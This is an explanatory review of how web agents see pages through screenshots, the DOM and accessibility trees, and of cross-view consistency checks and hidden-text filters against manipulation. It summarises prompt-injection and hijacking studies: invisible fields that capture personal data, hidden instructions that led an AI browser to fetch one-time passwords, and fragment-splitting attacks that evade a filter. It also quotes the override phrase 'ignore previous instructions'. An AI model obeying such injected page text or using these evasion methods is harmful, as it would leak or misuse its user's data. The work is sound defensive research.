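# Cross-view consistency checking as a defence against manipulated observations in web agents

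## How does a web agent see a page, and how can what it sees be manipulated?

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser to carry out a user's task, such as booking a hotel room or filling in a form. The model interacts with the page only through the software around it. At each step, this software sends the model the user's request and a representation of the current page. The model outputs an instruction, such as to click a certain button. The software executes the instruction and repeats the process with the resulting page.

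A web agent can observe a page through several representations, called views. One is the screenshot. Another is the DOM (document object model), the browser's live tree of the page's elements, text and attributes. A third is the accessibility tree, a simplified tree of roles, names and states that browsers make for screen readers and that agent software often uses too.

Cross-view consistency checking compares these views and treats a contradiction as a sign that somebody has manipulated the page or that the agent has misread it. Either matters because of the access agents have. Drawing on a year of running a commercial browser agent, Vardanyan (2025) argues in *Building Browser Agents* that even a 1% vulnerability rate is too high for an agent with its user's full privileges in banking, email and company systems.

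Agents already combine views of a page in ordinary use. *Build agent-friendly websites* (Kulikowski and More), Google's advice to site developers, describes agents that take a list of controls from the DOM and the accessibility tree, then consult a screenshot for layout and grouping. A consistency check compares these same views to find disagreements.

### One page, from the server to the screen

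A hotel's booking page might have a button that displays "Cancel" but has the accessible name "Confirm booking". An element's accessible name is its label in the accessibility tree. The page's document might also contain a paragraph urging the reader to add travel insurance, positioned outside the area that the screen can show.

The server sends text, which the browser parses into the DOM. Kosaka explains in *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)* that parsing never ends in an error because the browser silently repairs malformed markup. The browser also pauses parsing for scripts, because a script can rewrite the whole document. The DOM may therefore differ a good deal from what the server sent. On the booking page, the DOM contains the full paragraph and the button, with both its text and its separate written label.

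Next, the browser uses the page's style sheets and its default styles to work out the computed style of every element, meaning its final display properties. This step adds information without removing any.

Layout then gives elements boxes and coordinates, and is the first step at which content is lost. An element with the style `display: none` is left out of the layout tree, while one with `visibility: hidden` keeps its box but is invisible. A style sheet can also add text that enters the layout tree and appears on screen but is not in the DOM. The insurance paragraph gets a box like any other, with coordinates off the page.

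Painting sets the order in which the browser draws elements, and so which of two overlapping elements appears on top. The browser then turns the result into pixels, layer by layer, starting with the parts in or near the visible window. A screenshot of that window contains no roles or attributes, and it leaves out anything further down the page or covered by another element. The only address it can show for a link is whatever address the page displays as text.

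According to Chromium's *Blink Accessibility*, the documentation of the engine inside Chrome, the browser builds the accessibility tree from DOM nodes and layout objects once the layout has settled, in parallel with drawing the page. The screenshot and the accessibility tree therefore come from the same document, but neither derives from the other. The tree leaves out elements that styles hide with `display: none` or `visibility: hidden`, elements that the author has marked `aria-hidden`, and clutter such as whitespace and plain text wrappers. However, it always keeps the element that currently has the keyboard focus.

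"Hidden" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a working draft from the web's main standards body, does not count text as hidden if it is fully transparent, off screen or behind another object, and such text stays in the accessibility tree. The `aria-hidden` attribute has the opposite effect. It removes an element from the tree, as MDN's *ARIA* reference page explains, but does not by itself remove it from the screen.

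### How a button gets its name

The browser computes an accessible name by going through a list of possible sources in a fixed order, and the first one that yields any text wins. Leaving out some special cases, W3C's order is:

1. the text of other elements to which this element points as its label (`aria-labelledby`);
2. a label that the author wrote directly on the element (`aria-label`);
3. a label that the markup language itself provides, such as the alternative text of an image;
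4. the element's own content, including text from style sheets and from any elements nested inside it;
5. the tooltip.

The booking button has a written label, so the computation returns "Confirm booking" at the second source and never reaches the word "Cancel" at the fourth. The computation is working correctly, because the order is meant to let page authors name elements that have no text, such as a button with only an icon, and the standard does not require the written label to match what a sighted person reads.

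Names can even come from text that appears neither on the screen nor in the accessibility tree. W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* has a heading that displays "Accessibility Conformance Testing rules" but takes its name, "ACT rules", from a second heading hidden with `display: none`. Chromium keeps such hidden labels in its internal tree so it can use them for names.

The table shows where this leaves the booking page.

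| View | The button | The paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| DOM | text "Cancel", written label "Confirm booking" | full text |
| Computed style and layout | an ordinary box in the visible area | a box outside the area that can be shown |
| Screenshot | "Cancel" | nothing |
| Accessibility tree | a button named "Confirm booking" | full text |

If the author had hidden the paragraph with `display: none` instead, it would also have disappeared from the layout and the accessibility tree, and only agents that read the DOM could have found it. The table doesn't show what happens when somebody presses the button. That depends on a script or on the address the form is sent to, and either label could be the false one.

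### What reaches the model

Few agents give the model these views in full. Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Region4Web*, counted an average of 2,473 DOM nodes per page in a dataset of tasks on 137 real websites, where a task required a median of six actions on a page. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who built the pruning system Prune4Web, put a real page's DOM at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and warn that cutting it short loses vital information. Much of the DOM's bulk is wrapper markup. In one form that Vardanyan examined, a single text field took more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree.

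Even the accessibility tree can be too long, and developers trim it in different ways. When the tree exceeds a set limit, for example 50,000 characters, Vardanyan's agent uses a small language model to read the entire tree and the task history and pick the ranges worth keeping. In a test on long tasks, this cut the page description from about 10,000 tokens per step to between 500 and 1,000 and lowered total cost by 57%, although the agent made 34% more calls because it sometimes had to request content the small model had removed. Kwon and Lee group the tree into regions by purpose, pass on the relevant ones in full and briefly state the purpose of each of the others. With GPT-5.1, their method shortened the observation by 30%, and the success rate on the WebArena benchmark rose from 45.2% to 47.5%. A simpler option is to let the model request only part of the tree. Playwright's *Snapshots*,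 the documentation of a widely used browser-automation tool, describes requests for one branch, the top levels only, or the lines around a search term.

Screenshots lose detail as well. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, the service shrinks any image over 1,568 pixels on the long edge or 1.15 megapixels in total before passing it to a Claude 4.6 model. Kulikowski and More write that visual analysis may also discard elements under a transparent overlay and controls of 8 square pixels or less.

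Pruning can mislead a consistency check. If the insurance paragraph is missing from the text the model received, the small model may have dropped it as irrelevant, so its absence doesn't show that it was missing from the page. A check therefore has to compare the complete views, before pruning. Where the pruner is a language model, as in Vardanyan's design, it is the first model to read any text a manipulator has put on the page.

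### Pointing and naming

Agents also differ in how they identify what to click. Some use screen coordinates, as in an example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation where the model receives a screenshot and responds with a left click at 512, 742. Others use element references. Playwright gives every element in its snapshot a short reference, so the booking button might appear as `button "Confirm booking" [ref=e12]`, and the model responds with a click on e12.

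Each method has weaknesses. Vardanyan found that models that click by coordinate often miss small, crowded targets such as the 24-pixel day cells of a calendar. Models that work from a list of elements can't use what the list leaves out, which is why Playwright's *Vision Mode* offers clicks by coordinate for elements that the accessibility tree does not expose. A compromise is to draw numbered boxes on the screenshot and let the model choose a number. This works well with a handful of controls, but the screenshot becomes unreadable with hundreds.

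Websites can observe this difference. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran six agents 30 times each through a set of test pages and logged their mouse movements and keystrokes. On a page with a text field, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI moved the mouse more than 150 pixels and pressed some 40 to 70 keys. Skyvern and AutoGen, two open-source agents, submitted their text with almost no keystrokes because they act on elements through Playwright. Skyvern relies heavily on screenshots to find its target but acts through the DOM, so a mismatch between the two can lead it to act on something other than what it saw.

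Suppose a user asks an agent to abandon the booking. An agent that works from the screenshot sees "Cancel" and clicks it, while one that works from the accessibility tree finds no such button, only one that appears to do the opposite. An agent that receives both views has to choose which to trust, and the next section covers which one models tend to choose.

### What a consistency check does

A consistency check extracts claims about an element from each view and tests whether any two conflict, meaning that they can't both be true. The claims concern five properties: the element's text, existence, position, state (enabled or disabled, ticked or not) and destination (the address a link or form leads to). Write c(v, e, p) for the claim that view v yields about property p of element e. For the booking button, c(screenshot, button, text) is "Cancel" and c(accessibility tree, button, text) is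 "Confirm booking". The check flags element e if two views v and w yield conflicting claims c(v, e, p) and c(w, e, p) for some property p.

To apply this definition, the software must first match the element across both views. This is easy between the DOM and the accessibility tree, because Chromium gives an accessibility object the same identifier as its DOM node. Pixels have no identifiers, so for a screenshot the software can use the coordinates of the element's box, which Playwright can optionally include in its snapshot. It can then crop the screenshot to that box and read the text.

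The checker must also decide what counts as a conflict. In accessible names, line breaks and repeated spaces are reduced to single spaces, so a character-by-character comparison would flag harmless differences in spacing. Some views also lack information about some properties. A screenshot usually doesn't show a link's destination, and that missing information doesn't conflict with the address in the DOM.

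Existence is harder to compare than the other properties, because an element missing from one view doesn't always contradict a view that includes it. A paragraph missing from a screenshot could simply be further down the page. Its absence is evidence only if the screenshot should have shown it, which the check can find out by scrolling, or by using the layout to see whether the paragraph's box lies anywhere that scrolling could reach. The insurance paragraph fails this test because it is in the accessibility tree but no scroll position would bring it into view. The check therefore flags both discrepancies on the booking page, but it can't determine which version is true or whether anyone intended harm.

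### Three kinds of manipulation

A one-view manipulation changes what some views contain but leaves at least one other view truthful. The mislabelled button is an example, whichever of its labels is false. A consistency check can in principle catch this kind of manipulation, because the truthful view conflicts with the altered ones.

An all-view manipulation puts the same false information in every view. If the booking button displayed "Cancel" and had the accessible name "Cancel", but pressing it confirmed the booking, comparing its labels would reveal no mismatch. All the views come from one document, so whoever controls the document can make them match.

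The third kind is a change between observation and action. Vardanyan describes a "Cancel" button with the reference number 10 that is replaced by a "Delete" button with the same number when the page redraws. The views may agree with each other at each moment, but the page the model read differs from the page on which the software acts. Benign pages also change, though often only slightly or not at all. In Kwon and Lee's data, 52.9% of actions that stayed on the same page left its DOM unchanged, and 74.4% changed less than 5% of it.

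### Prompt injection, and who is in a position to attack

Prompt injection is text or imagery in a page that a model treats as an instruction even though it did not come from the user. It works because the user's request and the page's content reach the model in the same input, and models do not reliably distinguish between them. Vardanyan describes a demonstration by the security team at Brave, a browser maker, against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The user asked only for a summary of a page, but instructions invisible on the screen led Comet to fetch one-time passwords from the user's email.

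Injection and contradiction between views can occur separately. In the Comet case, the injected instructions were in the document but not on the screen, so a consistency check would have had a mismatch to detect. But injected instructions can also be visible. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents against instructions presented as helpful guidance for the user's task, in places such as comments and advertisements. It reports success rates of 80% to 100% across nine kinds of harm, including password leaks and unauthorised use of the camera. When such text is visible, it appears in every view, so there is no mismatch to detect. In the booking button case, the views contradict each other without any injected instruction.

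What an attacker can do to the views depends on where the attacker stands.

The site's owner has the most power because they write the markup, styles and scripts, and can alter one view or all of them, or change the page at a chosen moment. The owner may also be able to tell who is visiting. In their tests, Kang and colleagues identified all six of their agents, and distinguished them from human visitors and ordinary crawlers, with 100% accuracy. They propose the method as a way to protect content, but a dishonest owner could use it to show a false page only to agents, and all the views inside the agent's browser would then agree with one another.

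Someone who writes a post or review normally controls some text and perhaps a picture, while the site controls the markup around them. Shapira and colleagues assume an attacker of about this strength, who can place content but can't run code. They point out that injected text works against every type of agent, whereas instructions inside a picture reach only agents that read the screen. Such a picture is an unusual one-view manipulation because its words exist as pixels, while the DOM has only an image element with whatever description its author supplied.

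An advertiser gets a rectangle on someone else's page, often as a separate document in its own frame. Chromium builds a separate accessibility tree for each frame and joins them into one, so the model may read the advertisement and the page as a single text. The advertiser may control every view of what is inside the rectangle, but nothing outside it. Advertisers can also choose their audience, and Shapira and colleagues mention advertisements aimed at the customers of a particular bank.

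A malicious browser extension can rewrite an honest site's page after it reaches the user's browser. Shapira and colleagues note that agents which run as extensions have direct access to the DOM, the open tabs and the user's logged-in sessions, and a hostile extension with the same permissions would have the same access. The screenshot, the DOM and the accessibility tree then all reflect the altered page, and the only unaltered version is the text that the server sent. Comparing the DOM with that text is an unreliable check because a page's own scripts constantly rewrite the document, so the two will often differ even when nobody has tampered with the page.

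## What does an agent believe when its views of a page disagree?

Developers who give an agent both a screenshot and the accessibility tree usually do so that each view can fill gaps in the other, not to look for contradictions. Vardanyan attributes the gaps in the tree to site developers who did not do the extra work that full accessibility takes. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that an agent failed with either view alone. The agent had to deal with a privacy dialog before it could book a flight. With screenshots, it recognised the dialog but kept clicking in the wrong places until it ran out of steps. With the tree, it did not recognise that the dialog blocked the page, and it tried to use the controls behind it.

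Giving the model both views doesn't settle what it should do when they disagree. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025), the agent receives a tree and a screenshot with numbered elements. In the prompt, the developers warn the agent that an element's number may be missing from the screenshot and tell it to use the tree to select the right element. A consistency check would instead treat the missing number as a mismatch to investigate.

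### Invisible fields and a two-stage agent

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gave a first indication that a truthful screenshot offers little protection by itself. The study tested attacks on SeeAct, a two-stage agent that ran on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images. The first stage receives only the screenshot and describes the next action in words, for example typing the recipient's name. The second stage receives the screenshot and the page's HTML, and picks the element to act on. The researchers added form fields that were invisible on screen to saved copies of real pages, then ran 177 steps in which the user's task involved personal data.

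The first stage still produced normal descriptions because nothing in its screenshot had changed. In the second stage, the agent typed the personal data into the planted field in up to 70% of steps with GPT-4V. The rate varied widely with the kind of field and its position, and the averages across positions were between 38% and 45%. Adding a warning about injected content to the agent's instructions made almost no difference.

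The researchers also tried to make the agent type out the user's whole request. This never worked while the planted text was invisible, because the first stage decides what to type. When they made the text faintly visible, it worked up to 16% of the time.

The second stage had the truthful screenshot too, and it still chose the planted field. The experiment can't show why, because the model had to choose from a list of HTML elements and may have been unable to tell which entry matched which field in the screenshot. These rates were measured on GPT-4V and two open models of its generation, so they are poor estimates for current agents.

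### Changing one view at a time

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, designed an experiment to separate what a model can read on a screen from what it bases its answers on. They built 735 test items, called probes, from real web pages, phone screens and desktop programs. Each probe asks about one detail of the interface, such as the text on a highlighted control, and offers a fixed set of answers. The model receives the screenshot, a text view (the DOM, the accessibility tree or an equivalent), or both. The correct answer is always what a person would read on the screen, and a simple program scores the responses.

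In one probe, researchers changed the text of a DOM node to "Budget Truck" while the matching control in the screenshot was still labelled "Reservations". They compared the model's answers when it received the screenshot alone, both views in agreement, and both views in conflict. Only the text view differs between the last two conditions, so any difference in the answers must come from that change.

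Of the 735 probes, 120 are web probes with edited text like this one, and 110 have edits that misstate what kind of control a phone or desktop screen displays. The other 505 are unedited and consist of 225 mismatches from live websites, 250 phone elements that might be missing from the screen, and 30 ordinary phone controls for comparison.

The study's main measure, the Perception-Fusion Gap (PFG), counts only the probes that a model can read. For probe i, let a(i) be the value on the screen and b(i) the false value in the text view. Let C be the set of probes for which the model answers a(i) from the screenshot alone. Then

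PFG = (1 / |C|) × Σ 1[answer to probe i with both views = b(i)], summed over all i in C,

where |C| is the number of probes in C, and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In words, the gap is the share of correctly read probes on which the model switches to the false value once it also has the text view.

OpenAI's gpt-5.4, for example, read 111 of the 120 web probes correctly from the screenshot (93%). When it was also given the conflicting text view, it gave the false value on 57 of those 111, so its gap is 57/111, or 0.51. It gave the screenshot's value on the other 54. It also gave the false value on all nine probes it had failed to read from the screenshot, making 66 of 120 in total (55%). The gap excludes those nine because the model may have been unable to read them.

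| Model | Correct from the screenshot alone | Followed the text view in a conflict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 93% | 55% | 0.51 |
| gpt-4o | 92% | 72% | 0.69 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 90% | 61% | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 77% | 0.71 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 79% | 0.75 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 51% | 0.45 |

A model could pass the screenshot test without reading the control, by guessing from the rest of the page. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues showed the four open models (the last four in the table) only a tight crop of the control, and recalculated the gap for the probes they read correctly from the crop. The gap rose slightly for the two Qwen models, to 0.34 and 0.77, and barely changed for the other two.

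### Is it a mistake to follow the text?

The DOM could be the truthful view, so an agent that follows it isn't obviously wrong. Two people looked at the screenshots and text views of 120 probes, 40 each from the web, phone and desktop sets, and picked the value on the screen. They chose the false value on about 3% of all probes and 5% of the web ones. Most of their other misses were on small web images they marked as unreadable.

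The comparison may favour the people somewhat, since the models' standard instructions were neutral about which view to trust. When the researchers told gpt-5.4 that the screenshot was authoritative, its gap fell from 0.51 to 0.05. Much of the gap therefore comes from a default preference that a developer can change, at least while the model is only answering questions. A later section covers a comparison of four remedies, in which the same instruction barely helped once models had to click.

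Text views also help when the screen is hard to read. With the control blurred, two of the open models scored 54% and 59%, close to chance. A truthful text view raised their scores to 95% and 100%. An agent that ignored the text view would lose this help, so the problem is that the models also defer to it when the screen is legible.

### One copied value

To find out what in the text view causes the switch, the researchers blanked out Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal input for only the words of the false value, leaving the rest of the text view in place. The model went back to the on-screen answer in 63% of the web cases where it had followed the text, compared with 3% when they blanked out the same number of random tokens. The contrast was similar for OS-Atlas-7B (56% against 5%) and weaker for InternVL3-8B (30% against 8%). In most of InternVL3's cases, something else must have contributed.

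Nobody outside OpenAI can do this to gpt-5.4, so the researchers edited its prompt instead. The model followed the text view 55% of the time with the unedited prompt, 14% when they deleted the false value but kept the text around it, and 24% when they put the screenshot before the text. Shortening or reformatting the text view changed the rate by at most 3 percentage points. Most developers give little thought to the order of the two views, but in this test it had a large effect on which one the model followed.

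The effect is mostly limited to words. When the text view described an icon or a switch on a phone screen as a text label, five of the seven models went with what the screen showed on 80% to 98% of probes. The exceptions were gpt-5.4-nano and OS-Atlas-7B, the latter of which had been fine-tuned to act on lists of elements. Training an agent to use such lists may also make it more likely to trust them.

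### Pages that nobody edited

The same models often gave wrong answers on live pages that the researchers had not changed. Agent software may capture the DOM a moment before it takes the screenshot, and a clock, price ticker or counter can change in between. On 42 such stale snapshots, the four open models reported the outdated DOM value 38% to 88% of the time. These rates are uncertain because the probes were few and came from only 11 sites, but even the lower bounds of their 95% intervals range from 25% to 75%. A later section covers how often real pages contradict themselves in this way.

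When a written label or tooltip differed from the visible text, the models followed it on at most 8% of probes. The difference from stale prices seems to be that a stale price is a plausible answer to "what is the price?", while a description of a button isn't a plausible reading of the words on it. A "Cancel" button with the written label "Confirm booking" probably falls between the two, because the label describes the button but could also pass for its text.

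Phone screens provided another test that needed no editing, because their text views sometimes list elements that aren't on the screen. Two people confirmed that 114 such elements were absent. When given both views, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and OS-Atlas-7B reported these elements as visible in 99%, 94% and 75% of cases. Qwen3-VL-30B did so in only 19%, although it was one of the two models that deferred most to the edited text on web pages. A larger model can evidently be much better at noticing a missing element and still copy a false word from the text.

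### From a wrong answer to a wrong click

The researchers then tested how models act in MiniWoB++, a set of small scripted web tasks, and AndroidWorld, an emulated phone with ordinary apps. In each trial, they swapped the texts of two elements in the list that came with the screenshot, then asked the model to click the element with a certain label. The hijack rate, the share of trials in which an agent acts on the manipulated content, was 80% to 100% for three general-purpose open models. When the views agreed, the models clicked the wrong element in at most 5% of trials.

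How a model has to state its action made a great difference. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same 256 phone probes in four formats and measured how often it followed the false text:

- 11% when it answered with screen coordinates;
- 64% when it answered with an element's identifier;
- 90% when it answered with an element's position in the list;
- 98% when it answered with an element's text label.

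A model that has to name an entry in the list will look for the entry with the right words, and the manipulation has moved those words to the wrong entry. A model that gives coordinates can point at what it sees. But when this model gave coordinates, it missed its target on 43% of probes even when the views agreed. Two agents built to click by coordinate, UGround-7B and Aguvis-7B, did better, following the false text on 2% to 7% of probes and clicking wrongly in 5% and 11% of conflicts on the web tasks.

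Coordinates do not protect an agent from elements that exist only in the text either. When the researchers added a list entry that matched nothing on the screen and asked for it by name, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced a click for it in 84% of trials using coordinates, and OS-Atlas-7B did so in all of them.

A test with gpt-5.4 on the 120 web conflicts suggests that wrong clicks depend partly on what the model believes about the page, and not only on the false list. When its earlier answer had followed the text view, it clicked the wrong element 65% of the time. When its answer had correctly followed the screen, it still clicked the wrong element 26% of the time, and otherwise found no match in the list. Finding no match is much safer for the user than pressing the wrong button.

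### Does the agent notice afterwards?

An agent gets a new observation after every click, so it could in principle recover from a single error. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MiniWoB++ tasks of up to six clicks, with 62 episodes for each of three open models. The models succeeded in 77% to 86% of episodes when all views were truthful, but in only 21% to 29% when the texts were swapped at the first step alone.

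The models recovered less often on longer tasks. After following the false text at the first step, they still finished 41% to 63% of the tasks that needed only one correct click, but at most 3% of those that needed two or more.

The 3% figure partly reflects the choice of tasks. Nearly half of the episodes require the agent to press buttons in a fixed order, and a wrong first press may be impossible to undo. The researchers describe the failure as committing to an irreversible branch. An agent on an ordinary shopping site can usually go back a page or empty the basket, but the researchers did not measure how often it would do so. Their tasks are more like confirming a booking or sending a payment.

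### How far the results reach

The evidence is thinnest for the most capable models. The four open models have between 7 and 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The three closed models are all from OpenAI, and none of the seven is from Anthropic or Google. The researchers ran the closed models only in June 2026 and only on the original 310 probes. They used only open models for the live-page tests, the multi-step episodes and the comparison of action formats, which was done on phone screens.

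The answer format is another limitation, because a model had to choose one of the listed values and couldn't answer that the views disagreed. Some models may have detected the conflict but had no way to report it. This matters for a defence because an agent that reports a conflict can stop and ask the user. The results do show that a model with both views will often give the false value with no outward sign of a problem. A separate check avoids this by comparing the views before the model merges them into one answer.

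### What an extra view does without a check

Two studies of prompt injection compared agents that had one view of a page with agents that had two. Both studies used visible text that an ordinary user could post. Such text creates no mismatch between the views, so any benefit from the second view must have come from something other than noticing a mismatch.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a whole desktop computer, including its browser. It placed malicious instructions in forum comments, chat messages and shared files, and counted an agent as hijacked if it completed the injected task in at least one of three runs. Adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot lowered the hijack rate in six of seven configurations. The rate fell from 66% to 54% for GPT-4o and from 31% to 16% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It rose from 7.6% to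 8.5% for OpenAI's Operator, which was already the most resistant.

Success at the user's own task fell too, slightly for some agents and from 77% to 61% for Operator. Part of the drop in hijacks could therefore come from agents completing fewer tasks of any kind. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also attempted the injected task in a smaller share of cases in all seven configurations.

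Liao and colleagues suggest that models recognise an injection more easily as text than as pixels. Their test of an injection detector gives this idea mixed support. On 50 pages with injections, the detector running on GPT-4.1 caught 28% from the tree and 2% from the screenshot. With GPT-4o the order was reversed, at 8% from the tree and 30% from the screenshot. The comparison of views includes no models newer than early 2025. In a separate end-to-end test of newer models, hijack rates were 83% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the researchers did not report how adding the tree would have changed these rates.

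Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, made the opposite addition, giving a screenshot to an agent that already had the tree. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on a copy of Google Calendar and counted an agent as hijacked if it clicked the injected button or link. This happened in 9 of 104 runs with the tree alone and 11 of 105 with both views, a difference well within chance. With samples of this size, the true difference could still be several percentage points in either direction. The agent also rarely completed the user's task on this site, succeeding in 13 runs with the tree alone and 9 with both views.

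## How do filters find text that a person cannot see?

Text that never reaches the screen can't mislead an agent that reads only screenshots, so the simplest defence would be to withhold the page's text. But agents may then complete far fewer tasks. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 519 tasks across seven self-hosted websites. On the unmodified sites, GPT-5.4 completed about 61% of the tasks when it received the page as text and 10% when it received only screenshots. The gap was about 44 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21 for Claude Opus 4.7. The text and screenshot runs used different agent software, so the missing text may not explain the whole gap. Even so, most developers will want to keep the text and remove only what a person couldn't read.

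A filter that does this compares the views on a single property, existence. It knows that the DOM contains a piece of text and has to work out whether the screen shows it. There are two families of rule for this:

- A style rule reads an element's computed style and layout, and infers from them that the text is invisible. Text with an opacity of zero, for example, is fully transparent.
- A rendering rule works from the pixels. It crops an image of the page to the text's box, extracts the words with optical character recognition (OCR), and compares them with the words in the DOM.

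Style rules are fast, but they detect only the hiding methods they were written to catch. Rendering rules work for any hiding method, but they are slow and depend on OCR, which makes mistakes.

### Style rules and the live web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) applied a broad set of style rules to real pages. They took 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and searched the pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

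Of these injections, 10,779 were in places that browsers never display. HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, held 7,887 of them. Another 1,996 were in structured data meant for search engines, 675 in code comments and 221 in page metadata. Headers don't appear in the screenshot, the DOM or the accessibility tree, so about half of all the injections could reach a crawler but not a web agent that works from these views. An agent that reads raw HTML could find many of the others, but almost none of them would appear in an accessibility tree.

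The remaining 4,608 injections were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers reloaded those pages in January 2026, they classed 2,703 as hidden and 236 as visible. Another 1,583 had disappeared, and 86 were on pages that wouldn't load. Of the injections they could still check, 92% were hidden.

The table lists the rules behind this classification. Each hidden injection matched about three rules on average, so the counts add up to far more than 2,703. The last column gives the main weakness of each rule in general terms.

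| What the rule looks for | Injections matched | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast between text and background below 4.5 to 1 | 2,397 | flags pale but readable text, and is hard to apply over a picture |
| Another element on top | 1,860 | may flag text under a transparent element |
| Position outside the visible window | 1,802 | flags text that a person could scroll to |
| Font size of 1 pixel or less | 1,358 | misses text that is slightly larger but still unreadable |
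| Box no more than 1 pixel wide or high | 851 | flags text that spills out of its box and stays readable |
| `display: none` or `visibility: hidden` | 281 | flags closed menus and other content that appears on request |
| Clipping or masking | 108 | has to work out how much of the text remains |
| Stacking order below zero | 29 | flags text with nothing opaque in front of it |
| Opacity of zero | 20 | misses text that is almost transparent |
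| Large negative offset | 20 | misses text that a smaller offset moves out of view |

Some of these thresholds are loose enough to match readable text. The contrast threshold of 4.5 to 1 is the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for normal text, and plenty of grey text on ordinary sites falls below it. The window rule, as described, would match a paragraph at the bottom of any long page. Some of the 2,703 "hidden" injections may therefore be readable by anyone who scrolls down or looks closely.

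A few sites that repeat the same text also dominate the counts. The font-size rule matched 1,358 injections from only 11 sites, while the window rule matched injections from 131 sites. Across the whole dataset, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections.

The accessibility tree is a weak filter for hidden text. It omits elements with `display: none` or `visibility: hidden`, so it would remove the 281 injections that used these styles, about a tenth of the hidden ones. Most of the others would reach the model.

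Most of these injections do not try to steal from the agent's user. Khodayari and colleagues classified 4,093 as efforts to protect content or personal data from reuse and 3,096 as tests to expose bots, with some overlap between categories. Only 13 tried to extract secrets. Software that blocks every page with a hidden instruction would therefore keep users out of many sites whose owners only wanted to deter crawlers. Removing only the hidden text would be less disruptive.

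Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their study gives a lower bound. A search for stock phrases misses injections that are worded differently, written in most other languages or placed in pictures, as well as text that a site shows only to certain agents. The study also doesn't cover hidden text that gives no instruction, such as a false price.

### The Sentinel

Lan and Kaul (2026), in *The Cognitive Firewall*, built a much smaller set of style rules into a browser extension. Their guiding principle is that an agent must not reason over information that its user couldn't perceive. The component that enforces it, the Sentinel, checks a page before any of its text goes to the large model that plans the agent's actions. The published algorithm works as follows:

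1. Collect every piece of text in the DOM.
2. For each piece, look up the computed style of the element that directly contains it.
3. If the opacity is below 0.1 or the font size is close to zero, block the page and stop.
4. Otherwise, ask Gemini Nano, a small language model built into Chrome, whether the text is malicious. If the model answers "unsafe", block the page and stop.
5. If every piece of text passes, declare the page safe.

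Elsewhere, Lan and Kaul give the style rule as a formula with a third condition:

block if (opacity < 0.1) or (font size ≈ 0) or (position outside the viewport),

where the viewport is the visible window. The algorithm does not test position. Lan and Kaul write that the Sentinel spares content that is merely further down the page, but the algorithm has no step for telling such content apart from text that no scrolling could reach.

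A filter that checks only the element nearest the text can also miss hidden text. An element's opacity affects everything inside it, but the browser reports each element's opacity separately. A paragraph inside a transparent container can therefore be invisible even though the browser reports it as fully opaque.

Lan and Kaul tested the system on 1,000 samples that they generated themselves, about 680 of them attacks. Of these attacks, 240 used styles to hide text, and the Sentinel blocked 89 of the 240 (37%). A likely reason for the low rate is that some of the 240 relied on stacking order, which the algorithm doesn't test. The other two parts of the system, a cloud model that looks for manipulation and a guard that restricts the agent's actions, stopped most of the attacks that the Sentinel missed, and only six attacks succeeded overall.

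The paper does not report a false alarm rate for the Sentinel. It does report that the guard blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks.

The Sentinel's reported running time is 0.02 milliseconds in one place and 0.06 in another, compared with 288 milliseconds for the cloud model. Both times are too short for a model with 3.25 billion parameters to read every piece of text on a page, so they probably cover only the style tests. If so, the style tests take almost no time, but the fourth step could take much longer.

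On the live web, style tests for opacity and font size would catch at most 1,378 of the 2,703 hidden injections (51%). The share of sites is much smaller, at no more than 14 of 139 (10%).

Lan and Kaul also tried attacks that split an instruction into tiny fragments, and the Sentinel blocked none of them. Splitting text doesn't change its opacity or size, so the weakness seems to be the fourth step. The small model receives one fragment at a time, which is too little to recognise as an instruction. The cloud model put the fragments back together and stopped 93% of these attacks, and the guard stopped the rest.

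### Reading the pixels

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, took the other approach. His tool looks for hidden instructions in documents such as CVs and research papers, which some authors have used to influence automated screening or review. It handles PDF files and web pages. Its core is the OCR consistency test, which takes a document D and a block of text t:

1. Find R, the smallest region of D that contains t.
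2. Render R as an image.
3. Run OCR on the image to get the visible text o.
4. Compute Δ, the parts of t whose words are missing from o.

The block passes if Δ is empty. Otherwise, Δ is the hidden text. On a web page, each text node in the DOM is a block. The tool uses Playwright to render the page and find each node's box. If the box lies off the page, the crop has no area, so OCR returns nothing and every word counts as hidden.

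The region has to be small because the test compares words. If a hidden sentence sat near a visible one with the same wording, a large crop would contain those words, and the hidden sentence would pass the test.

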